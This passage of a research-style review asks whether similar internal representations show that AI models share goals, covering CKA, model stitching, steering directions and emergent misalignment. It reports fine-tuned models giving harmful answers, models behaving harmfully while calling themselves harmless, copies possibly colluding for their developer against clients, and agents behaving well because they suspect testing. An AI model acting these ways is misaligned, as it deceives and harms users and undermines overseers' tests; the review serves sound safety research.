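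Li and colleagues also removed one model's direction from another model. The medical version of Olmo gave harmful answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Removing random directions would show whether the insecure-code direction had a specific effect or whether this model is easy to disrupt. Either way, relying on the transfer that Soligo and colleagues found would have increased this model's harmful answers.

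### Models with no common ancestor

Two agents from different companies usually have different base models, so comparing their directions requires first learning a map from one model's hidden states to the other's.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared the directions that encode harmful behaviour in small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models, all fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Syed ran the models on 115 prompts, used ridge regression to find a matrix W that predicts a second model's hidden states from a first model's, and multiplied the first model's direction by W. Syed measured the outcome by counting the answers that contained code or references to insecure code when the prompt hadn't asked for any.

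Removing a model's own direction reduced this number by between 21 and 51 out of 115, and in three of the four models removing random directions had a much smaller effect. Six of the twelve possible transfers between families also reduced it, by between 13 and 46. But in all six, a random direction had at least half the effect of the mapped direction, so Syed concludes that the transfer was not specific to the direction.

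Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret. The outcome is a poor measure of harm because it includes harmless code and leaves out dangerous advice that contains no code. Syed also used the same 115 prompts to fit the map and to test the steering. Each layer has over a thousand neurons, so overfitting is very likely with so few prompts.

A convincing comparison across families would take five steps.

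1. Learn the map from a large and varied set of ordinary texts.
2. Check how well it predicts hidden states for texts left out of the fit.
3. Extract the direction in the first model and map it to the second.
4. Remove the mapped direction from the second model and count harmful answers to new questions.
5. Repeat this with the second model's own direction and with random directions that have gone through the same map.

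Sending the random directions through the map matters because the map turns any direction into a weighted sum of the second model's hidden states used to fit the map. The result therefore tends to lie among the directions that the second model uses, and removing it may disrupt that model more than removing an ordinary random direction would.

Other methods can transfer a direction between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns a map from a small model to a larger one of the same family and uses it to transfer steering vectors. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps the hidden state itself into the other model's space, steers it there and maps the resulting change back. Both methods would need the same controls to show that two unrelated models encode harm in the same way.

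### Style, topic, character or plan

A shared direction that changes behaviour when removed is better evidence of agreement than overall similarity, because the behaviour depends on that direction. It is still hard to know what the direction encodes.

The harm directions of two models can have a high cosine because of something other than harm. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state increases with intent to harm and another with bluntness. In model A, harmful answers differ from harmless ones by (1, 3) on these coordinates, and in model B they differ by (−1, 3). The cosine between the two directions is 0.8, although their intent components have opposite signs.

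Nadaf has the best evidence against style or topic as the explanation for the reckless-speaker structure. The model read the same answers in both conditions, so their wording and subject could not have produced the difference between conditions. Nadaf also extracted directions for style and topic, and about 82% of the reckless-speaker structure lay outside the style directions and about 90% outside the topic directions.

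That leaves the possibility that the direction encodes a character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering the original GPT-4o along this feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models against it suppressed their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, including ones for sarcasm and manipulation. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains.

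If this is right, two fine-tuned models may have the same direction because both inherited the same villain character from their base model. The similarity would be real and could be used to predict how the models treat users, but it would not show that they had come to agree on anything.

Some evidence doesn't fit the idea of a single villainous character. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled their training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer. Models that they had only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The inverted-persona models, which behaved harmfully but described themselves as harmless, are also hard to explain as one consistent character.

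A model can also give harmful answers by applying a habit that suits one setting to another where it doesn't. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on reasonable advice to keep and share research data. The models then gave bad advice about private data, such as app users' records, 12% to 31% of the time, up from at most 2.4% before fine-tuning. They remained mostly harmless on other subjects. A judge that scores only harm would group these answers with malicious ones.

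Even if two models shared a direction that encoded real malice, they would not necessarily share a plan. Two con artists can both despise their victims and still compete for the same victim. The experiments here measure how each model answers users' questions on its own. They don't test which outcomes a model prefers, or whether it would help another model achieve them. One could test this by having two fine-tuned models with similar harm directions bargain over something both are trying to get, and checking whether they treat each other better than they treat an unaltered model.

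## Same behaviour with different representations, and the reverse

Removing a single direction changed how some fine-tuned models behaved. Most similarity scores compare whole representations, however, and it is less clear how closely these scores relate to behaviour. Two networks can have different hidden states and always give the same output, or have identical hidden states and always give different outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for a network simple enough to analyse exactly.

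### Two layers and an invertible matrix

The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden state h = W₁x. It then multiplies h by a readout matrix W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x.

To change the representation without changing the output, take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

exactly as before, but the hidden state is now Qh. The dot product between the hidden states of two inputs, h and h′, goes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. Unless Q only rotates, reflects or rescales the hidden states, this changes the pattern of similarities that CKA compares.

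Keeping W₁ and replacing the readout W₂ with another matrix changes the output but leaves every hidden state the same, so CKA is 1 whatever the new readout is.

The three networks below show both cases. Each receives two numbers, and the example input is (3, 2).

| Network | Hidden state | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | h₁ + h₂ | 5 |
| B | (30, 0.2) | h₁/10 + 10h₂ | 5 |
| C | (3, 2) | −h₁ − h₂ | −5 |

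If the two input numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, the CKA between A and B is 0.71, and the CKA between A and C is 1. By CKA, A is therefore more similar to C, which always gives the opposite answer, than to B, which always gives the same answer. The gap can be much larger in wider networks. If hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, stretching one direction far enough lowers CKA to about 0.1, even though the readout can still undo the stretch.

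### Which solutions survive noise

Many such networks exist for most training tasks. Braun and colleagues describe four types of solution that all reach the lowest possible training error but differ in what else they minimise. In the table, X holds the training inputs and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

| Solution type | Also minimises | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
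| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the data, except for rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the data, except for rotation and reflection |

The first two types allow considerable freedom. For example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly. Each of the last two types allows only one pattern of similarities between inputs. These two patterns usually differ, so a network of one type and a network of the other can look different even when both compute the same function.

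Braun and colleagues also let networks drift at random among solutions of each type, and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. On average, R² was only slightly higher for networks that computed the same function than for networks that computed different ones. R² depended mainly on the types of solution being compared.

Performance on new data doesn't remove this freedom, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. A network with one neuron per layer shows why. Its output is w₂w₁x, and suppose the task requires w₂w₁ = 1. If random errors ε₁ and ε₂ disturb the weights, the output for x = 1 is off by

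w₂ε₁ + w₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

If the errors are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the average squared error is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. With σ = 0.1, this is 0.02 when both weights are 1, but 1.00 when they are 10 and 0.1. Noise in the input affects both versions equally because it is multiplied only by the product w₂w₁, which is 1 in both.

In a wider network, the same penalty applies to every hidden direction, so stretching some directions and shrinking others makes the network fragile, but rotating them does not. Braun and colleagues prove that when noise like this is suitably scaled between the two layers, only the minimum representation-norm solutions have the lowest expected error. Two networks that do the same task and are both as robust as possible to this noise therefore have a CKA of 1.

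Noise limits how many representations can produce a given behaviour, but models with the same representation can still behave in opposite ways, because flipping the sign of the readout changes neither ‖W₁X‖² nor ‖W₂‖². If A is as robust as possible at its task, then C is as robust as possible at the opposite task, and their hidden states are identical.

### Nonlinear networks

Real networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, and nobody has a complete description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues instead trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its representation without changing its behaviour. They rearranged the hidden states of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

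That experiment preserved only the labels. Four other changes preserved the exact outputs on the training data:

- multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
- adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0;
- duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- changing weights that only matter for inputs absent from the training data, such as those from pixels that are always blank.

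Across eight training runs, noise in the weights raised error faster in networks altered in the first three ways than in the originals. For instance, the added neurons become harmful when noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero. Duplication did less damage because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. Only the fourth change made networks more sensitive to noise in the input.

Ordinary training may favour robust solutions. The original digit network started from small weights and learned a representation that reflected its task. Braun and colleagues suggest that methods that keep weights small may partly explain why separately trained networks resemble each other. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that pairs of linear autoencoders agreed reliably only when trained with a penalty on large weights.

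*Contravariance Theory* argues that networks without redundant neurons have few ways to solve a hard task. Suppose two such networks agree at their last layer up to a linear map. The paper proves that, except in cases with probability zero, their neurons also match one to one in earlier layers, apart from scale. This is possible because the nonlinear steps act on each neuron separately, which prevents a linear map from mixing neurons freely.

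For Transformers, the paper proves a one-to-one match for components inside each layer, but only a match up to a linear map for the main stream of hidden states that runs between layers. It leaves open whether real networks meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also can't be applied to A and C if we know only that their hidden states match, because its proof works backwards from the end of the network.

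### What a network could read out

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two networks' representations are similar, the networks are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. This seems to contradict the case of networks A and C, which have identical representations but opposite outputs.

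The conflict disappears once one looks at the definitions. Write X for the input, Z₁ and Z₂ for the two networks' hidden states, and Y for the correct answer to some task. The representations are similar if

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

which means that neither hidden state contains any information about the input that the other lacks. They are functionally similar for the task if the same holds with Y in place of X. If Y depends only on X, hidden states with the same information about X must have the same information about Y, and the theorem follows.

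Y is the correct answer, and the definition doesn't refer to either network's output. Almudévar and Ortega say that two networks can be functionally similar and still make different predictions. The networks' predictions need to match only if both have perfect readouts, which extract all the information available. A and C are functionally similar by this definition, because x₁ + x₂ can be worked out from the hidden states of either.

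Two accountants with the same books could both work out a company's true profit, but one may report it and the other hide it. The theorem is about what the books contain, but behaviour depends on what each accountant does with them.

"Representational similarity" also has a broader meaning here than in CKA. A and B count as fully similar, because multiplying by Q⁻¹ recovers A's hidden states from B's. To allow for stricter comparisons, Almudévar and Ortega use usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. If H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average prediction error that predictors in the family V can achieve from Z, measured by cross-entropy, then

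I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z),

where ∅ means predicting without seeing Z. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but none of it is usable by readers without the key.

Their practical score is the lower of two R² values, one for predicting each network's hidden states from the other's, using only maps from the chosen family. A and B score 1 if the family includes all linear maps plus a constant, but less than 1 if it includes only rotations and uniform rescaling. In experiments, CKA accounted for 94% of the variation in the version with rotations and rescaling.

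The theorem also holds under these limits, provided that applying two allowed maps in a row is itself allowed. The proof converts the first network's hidden states into the second's and passes them to the second network's readout. It doesn't use the first network's readout, so it can't show what that network will do.

In 2026, Almudévar and Ortega tested the relationship between representational and functional similarity in 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition models. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance of high functional similarity also approached 1. Functional similarity was often high even when representational similarity was low, presumably because two networks can discard different details that don't affect the task. None of the models was a Transformer, and the researchers compared only models trained on the same dataset, so the experiment didn't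 include pairs like A and C.

### Model stitching

Almudévar and Ortega measured functional similarity by model stitching. One passes an input through the early layers of a first network, converts the resulting hidden state with a connector, and feeds it to the later layers of a second network:

output = later layers of network 2 ( T ( early layers of network 1 (x) ) ).

Both networks stay frozen, and training adjusts only the connector T, which is usually a linear map. If the stitched network is about as accurate as the second network was on its own, researchers call the two networks compatible at the point where they are joined.

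Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose the first network encodes both the breed and the pose of a dog, and the second encodes only the breed. The first can be stitched into a network that recognises breeds, but the second can't be stitched into one that recognises poses. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch both ways, divide the accuracy of each stitched network by the receiving network's own accuracy, and keep the lower ratio.

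Successful stitching shows that the first network's hidden states keep the inputs apart well enough for the connector and the second network to do the task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects stitching to measures like CKA by showing that a kernel-based similarity score can bound the error after stitching. Many researchers have drawn the stronger conclusion that compatible networks capture similar information.

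Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so that a network could identify an image by either its colour or its shape. They then stitched a network that had learned to use only colour into one that had learned to use only shape. The combined network was more accurate than the shape network on its own.

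The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed that possibility. They also tried senders that had nothing to do with the receiver's task. These are the best accuracies from three of their experiments:

| Source of hidden states | Receiving network recognises | Stitched accuracy | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patches of colour | Handwritten digits | 100% | 99.0% |
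| Photographs | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clusters of random numbers | Photographs | 100% | 76.1% |

The random clusters did not come from a network. Smith and colleagues think stitching worked mainly because the hidden states formed well-separated groups, which the connector could match to the receiver's categories. When they made the groups less distinct, accuracy fell.

The colour-and-shape experiment is the fairer criticism of stitching, because the connectors in the table were trained on a new set of labels, which goes beyond stitching's normal use. But the tests with new labels still show how much a linear connector can do. In another one, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the connector so that the stitched network labelled each digit as the next one up. This also worked, especially in later layers. A connector can therefore reverse the meaning of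 a hidden state, turning "accept" into "reject", and still count as a success.

### A stricter stitching test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a remedy in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that uses image changes with little effect on the first network's hidden state. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same hidden state in the first network as the original. They train the connector on these artificial images, with the second network's own response to each as the target, and then test it on ordinary images.

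If both networks rely on the same features, the second network should respond to the artificial image much as it does to the original. But if the first network relies only on colour, the artificial image may have the right colour and no recognisable shape. A second network that relies on shape will then respond to it quite differently, and the connector will learn a map that fails on ordinary images.

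One experiment compared a normal network with one that had learned to classify photographs by the colour of a few added pixels. Ordinary stitching made the two look similar in the deeper layers, but a stricter test reduced the similarity to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights kept more of their similarity under the stricter test.

The method also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images, two kinds that had looked similar in earlier stitching work. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed true similarity to check the results against.

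### Moving CKA without changing behaviour

The freedom in Braun and colleagues' networks suggests that researchers should be able to change a CKA score at will. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed roughly that. According to Klabunde and colleagues' summary, Davari's team started with two identical representations and moved a single input's hidden state in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. The team could also alter several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on functional similarity.

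One input can have this much influence because CKA weights directions by their variance. When a single hidden state moves far enough away, nearly all the variance lies between it and the rest. Averaged over the choice of input, CKA then approaches

√D / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective number of dimensions in the original representation. With 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, that is 0.001, although 9,999 hidden states haven't moved. If the displaced one moved in a direction the readout ignores, no output changes at all.

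The upward bias of uncorrected CKA can also mislead in practice. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines its effect on fingerprinting, which tests whether one language model derives from another. One fingerprinting method uses only 200 inputs. With that many inputs and 4,096 neurons, two tables of unrelated random noise would score about 0.95, which could be mistaken for proof of copying.

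CKA is still useful. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted neurons from image networks, and CKA tracked the resulting changes in behaviour better than measures based on canonical correlation. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, one representation is nearly a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. A high corrected score is therefore good evidence that two networks have similar hidden states. But because a single outlier or some redundant neurons could cause a low score, it is weak evidence that the networks behave differently.

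### Comparing mistakes

To find out whether two networks behave alike, one can simply compare their outputs. Plain agreement is misleading when both are good at a task, because two networks that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most answers. Error consistency, a measure from 2020, corrects for this:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of questions that both networks get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is the share one would see if their mistakes were independent.

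Suppose two networks each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so the expected share is 0.82. If 80 of their mistakes fall on the same questions, both are right on 880 and both wrong on 80, so the observed share is 0.96 and κ is 0.78. If 10 mistakes coincide, κ is 0.

Goel and colleagues developed a softer version in 2025 that uses the probabilities networks assign to their answers. Athanasiadis and colleagues used a related quantity, also from Goel and colleagues, called agreement probability. This is the chance that two networks would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities. To calculate it, one multiplies the two networks' probabilities for each possible answer and adds up the products. If one network gives two options 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6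 and 0.4, the result is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. Comparing only their top answers would count this as agreement, even though the second network is much less certain.

Output measures detect differences in the readout, which a comparison of earlier activations can't. If networks A and C accepted an offer when their output was positive and rejected it when their output was negative, they would disagree on every offer, despite a CKA of 1. Output measures also require no access to the networks' internals and no assumption about which layers correspond. For agents that write free text, however, researchers first have to turn the outputs into choices or scores they can compare.

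Two networks can give the same outputs without reaching them in the same way or ever having interacted, as the agents trained separately to choose the same actions illustrate. Agreement also depends on the inputs. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the colour and shape networks were both over 98% accurate on images where each digit had its own colour, so they gave the same answer for nearly all of them. With the ten colours assigned at random, they would agree on only about one image in ten. Comparing two agents by their outputs therefore requires test cases like the randomly coloured images, where agents that behave the same way for different reasons would make different choices.

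## Shared representations and opposed goals

Two networks with identical hidden states can act in opposite ways if their readouts differ. But two agents can have opposed goals even when their networks are identical, including the readouts, as when a program learns a game by playing against itself.

### One network on both sides of the board

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from little more than the rules. It trained on games in which one network guided the moves of both players, including 44 million games of chess. All three games are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

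The network takes a position s and computes

(p, v) = f(s),

where p is a list of move probabilities and v is the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) refers to the two readouts that produce these outputs as the policy head and the value head. Training reduces the squared difference between v and the actual result, and moves p towards the moves that a search through possible continuations favoured.

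One network can play both sides because its input depends on whose turn it is. One set of grids marks the pieces of the player about to move, another marks the opponent's pieces, and the board is turned to face that player about to move. The result attached to each position is also the result for the player whose turn it is, as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains for AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. If White wins a game, the target is +1 for every position with White to move and −1 for every position with Black to move.

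Suppose it is White's turn, and White has a 70% chance of winning, a 20% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing. The position is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 to White and 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 to Black. A program can therefore value a move by evaluating the next position from the opponent's side and reversing the sign:

V(s) = max over moves of −V(next position).

If White has three moves, leading to positions worth 0.2, 0.1 and −0.6 to Black, White should choose the last because it is worst for Black. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) trains a network directly on this rule, known as negamax, and compares it with AlphaZero, which learns from the final results of games.

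Suppose two copies of AlphaZero play each other. Their networks are identical, so they have a CKA of 1 and give the same move probabilities and values for the same position. But one copy can win only if the other loses. The conflict comes from which side each copy is playing, which no comparison of the two networks would show.

Someone who wants to know whether two agents will help each other in a particular game or negotiation needs to know what they are aiming for there. This is true even of AlphaZero, which has no lasting goal of winning as either colour and can play White in one game and Black in the next.

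### Goals that refer to oneself

The two copies conflict because the goal "I win" refers to a different outcome for each. Two identical agents with the goal "I get the dollar" conflict for the same reason, but they would want the same outcome if their goal were "the hospital gets the dollar".

Many goals lie between these extremes. Suppose each agent scores an outcome by

own payoff + b × the other agent's payoff,

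and both agents have the same b. They have to choose between option X, which pays 6 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and option Y, which pays 3 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2.

| b | Agent 1's scores for X and Y | Agent 2's scores for X and Y | Preferred options |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (spiteful) | 4 and −1 | −4 and 1 | X and Y |
| 0 (selfish) | 6 and 3 | 2 and 4 | X and Y |
| 0.5 | 7 and 5 | 5 and 5.5 | X and Y |
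| 1 (impartial) | 8 and 7 | 8 and 7 | Both X |

The two agents are identical in every row, but they agree only in the last. Whether they agree depends on the value of b, so knowing that both have the same b isn't enough to tell. Similarity can make conflict more likely, because agents with the same tastes compete for the same scarce things. Two copies of a trading program may bid against each other for the same shares, whereas programs that value the shares differently could trade with each other.

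The same can happen with language models. Suppose one copy of a model negotiates a lease for a landlord and another copy negotiates for the tenant. Their opposed goals come from their instructions, so if a researcher runs both copies on a probe dataset without those instructions, their CKA is 1.

But the copies may also have goals that their instructions don't override. For example, both might refuse to forge a reference. If training had made both prefer their developer's commercial success, they might cooperate at the expense of both clients. Identical weights would then be a reason to expect cooperation, because this goal doesn't refer to the agent that has it. So two agents can agree about some outcomes and conflict over others, and a claim that they share goals should specify which outcomes it covers.

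### Human-like representations and human values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the strongest case for a link between representations and values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (NeurIPS 2024). They consider an assistant that learns a person's values from feedback. If the person penalises it for stealing candy, it should infer that stealing other things is also wrong, without trying them all. It is more likely to make this inference if it represents these actions as similar, as the person does.

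In their theoretical model, a teacher rates some actions and a student predicts the teacher's ratings of new ones. The student's prediction is

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the ratings the student has seen, K holds the similarities among the rated actions, and K* holds the similarities between rated and new actions. With two rated actions and one new one, and some simplifying assumptions, this becomes

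ŷ = g (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p),

where g is the new action's similarity to each rated action and p is the similarity between the rated actions.

Suppose the teacher rates shoplifting at −3 and pickpocketing at −2, and p is 0.5. A student that represents stealing a bicycle as fairly similar to both, with a g of 0.6, predicts a rating of −2 for it. A student with a g of 0.2 predicts about −0.7, so it might steal the bicycle if it rated the alternatives lower. If the teacher's own g is 0.6, the second student's error comes entirely from its representation. In the model, the error grows as the student's similarities differ more from the teacher's, and mismatches in K* matter more than mismatches in K.

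Wynn and colleagues first tested this in more than 2,300 simulated runs with 50 actions, each assigned a random moral score. At each step, an agent chose one of ten available actions and received a reward based on that action's score. The researchers gave each agent a table of similarities between actions, corrupted to varying degrees. Agents whose tables were closer to the original tended to earn higher average rewards, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 depending on the learning method. They also tended to take fewer immoral actions, with a correlation of −0.70 to −0.80.

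They then used 50 written descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. People rated the similarity of each pair of actions, and rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and loyalty. Twenty language and embedding models produced alternative similarity tables, whose correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. For each table, a simple learning program was trained on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

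More human-like tables led to better choices among the new actions. The correlation between human-likeness and average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity and 0.41 for honesty. It was positive for all ten qualities except difficulty, which is not really a value. As the theory predicted, the correlation for morality rose to 0.77 when the researchers compared only the similarities between practised and new actions.

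A control experiment shows that the choice of representation can matter a great deal. The program chose an action with a morality score below 50 about 18 times in 1,000 steps when it used people's own similarity judgements, and about 438 times when it judged similarity by the length of the descriptions.

The results during practice were less consistent. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like tables took bad actions slightly more often. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to actions that scored just below the cut-off of 50. The effect was much weaker when nine large language models chose the actions themselves, with correlations of 0.10 for reward and −0.16 for immoral actions. These models hardly ever chose immoral actions, so there was little variation to explain.

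### Learning a value and holding it

These experiments show that human-like representations make human values easier to learn, but not that an agent with such representations holds those values. In the equation for ŷ, the representation determines K and K*, while the values enter separately, through y. Reversing the sign of every rating reverses the sign of every prediction and leaves the size of the errors unchanged. The same student would therefore learn a preference for cruelty as quickly as one for kindness.

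The simulations have the same symmetry. An earlier version of *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* gives the similarity of actions i and j as

6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|,

where mᵢ and mⱼ are their moral scores. Reversing the sign of every score leaves all the similarities the same. The table shows which actions are about equally good or bad, but not which end of the scale is good. The agents learned that from their rewards.

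Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment, and acknowledge that someone could use the same methods to teach an agent harmful values. Their results may still suggest that if two agents both receive honest feedback about the same person's values, the one with the more human-like representation will probably end up closer to those values. Applying this inference requires knowing what feedback the agents received, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

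### Later tests in language models

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) changed language models' representations directly. They took 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions and turned each into ten scores for how strongly the action exemplified categories such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. If the scores placed one action clearly closer to a second than to a third, training adjusted the model's hidden states to do the same. A second training term kept the model's predictions of ordinary text close to the original model's.

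For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other copies of the models to answer with the right moral judgements, using a standard method called direct preference optimization. They also repeated the first method with the human judgements shuffled among the actions. The table shows how often attacks from the HarmBench collection got each version to comply with a harmful request.

| Model | Original | Trained on similarities | Trained on shuffled similarities | Trained on answers |
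|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 14.7% | 23.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

This was an intervention, like the removal of the chaser's shared dimensions, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. The Qwen models may have improved partly because they refused more often in general, since they also refused more harmless requests. That doesn't explain the result for gpt-oss-20b, which became much better at separating harmful from harmless requests. But gpt-oss-20b had little room for improvement on HarmBench, and shuffled training produced two thirds of its gain.

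Training on similarities also did not specify which actions the model should prefer. Swapping the labels "care" and "harm" throughout the data would leave every distance between actions the same, so the training could teach a model to group harmful actions together but not to avoid them. The models presumably already tended to refuse harmful requests, and the new representations helped them recognise more of these requests. Better recognition might well make a model that sought to cause harm more effective at doing so.

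In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how models prioritise one value over another. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained four open models on 49 of these values, using a separate copy of each model for each value. They then tested the copies in scenarios where two values favoured different actions.

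Liu and colleagues represented values inside a model using methods such as extracting a direction from responses that supported or opposed a value, as other researchers had done for harmful answers. The more similar two values' representations were, the more training on one tended to increase adherence to the other. The rank correlation between similarity and this effect was 0.45 for the best method, compared with 0.05 when similarity was measured from the values' written descriptions. Representations of a value in use therefore predicted the effects of training much better than its definition did, though they left most of the variation unexplained.

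The pattern of similarities among the values was also much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests that the models organise values in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they have the same priorities. Two voters can agree on which parties are close to one another and still vote for parties at opposite ends of the spectrum. Within each model family, the 49 copies began with the same pattern and ended with different priorities, although training may have changed the pattern too.

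### High similarity as evidence

High similarity could be evidence of common goals without proving it. How strong that evidence is depends on how often pairs without common goals also have high similarity. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose half of all pairs of agents have common goals, and that similarity is high in 95% of those pairs and in 90% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives

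P(common goals | high similarity) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

High similarity raises the probability that two models have common goals only from 0.50 to 0.51. The 90% figure for pairs without common goals is high because models trained on much the same text tend to resemble one another whatever their goals. If only 10% of those pairs had high similarity, the same finding would raise the probability to about 0.90.

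Repeating the measurement wouldn't help much. Even ten independent findings of this strength would raise the probability only to 0.63, and ten similarity scores computed from the same hidden states are far from independent.

With the original figures, low similarity would be more informative. It occurs in 5% of pairs with common goals and 10% of pairs without, so it would lower the probability of common goals to one third. In practice, though, redundant neurons or a single outlier can lower a score for reasons unrelated to goals.

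### What would make the inference stronger

A better test would examine a representation that affects the agent's choices. For instance, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the hidden states controls whether a chat model refuses a request. To find out whether two agents share goals, one could look for a direction that encodes how much the other agent stands to gain.

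Researchers would then have to intervene on it. If they made the other agent's gain look larger, an agent that wanted its partner to do well would more often choose the option that helps the partner. A rival would choose it less often, and an indifferent agent's choices wouldn't change. This would estimate the sign of b in the earlier formula. As a control, researchers would also need to intervene on other directions that affect choices just as strongly, as in the chaser experiment.

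Two agents can respond to the same intervention in the same way and still have opposed goals. If researchers removed the representation of which side has more pieces from two copies of AlphaZero playing each other, both would probably play worse in the same way. That would show that the copies rely on the same mechanism, but they would still be trying to beat each other.

The agents also need to face choices where their interests diverge. If one option gives them 6 and 4 and another gives them 3 and 2, a selfish agent and an impartial one will both choose the first. The choice between X and Y in the table is more informative, because two selfish agents would disagree about it and two impartial agents would agree.

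Swapping the agents' roles would help separate the effects of instructions from those of lasting preferences. If a model favours the landlord only when it represents the landlord, the preference comes from its role. If it also favours the landlord when it represents the tenant, its instructions don't explain the preference, and another copy of the model may well share it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that pairs with common goals pass such a test 80% of the time and other pairs pass 20% of the time. A pass would raise the probability of common goals from 50% to 80%.

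### The limits of watching behaviour

How agents act when their interests diverge may be the best test, but it also leaves their goals uncertain, so researchers still have reason to examine activations. Suppose an agent gives up a bonus to help its partner in all 50 tests. It may want the partner to do well, expect favours in return, or have worked out that someone is testing it. All three explanations predict the same choices, so another 50 tests of the same kind wouldn't help to decide between them.

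Researchers could vary the tests, for example by making it clear that the agents will never meet again. It is harder to convince an agent that nobody is watching. If researchers could find the direction in the agent's internal representations that encodes being observed, they could suppress it and check whether the agent still gave up its bonus. They would first have to show that the direction encodes this, which may be difficult.

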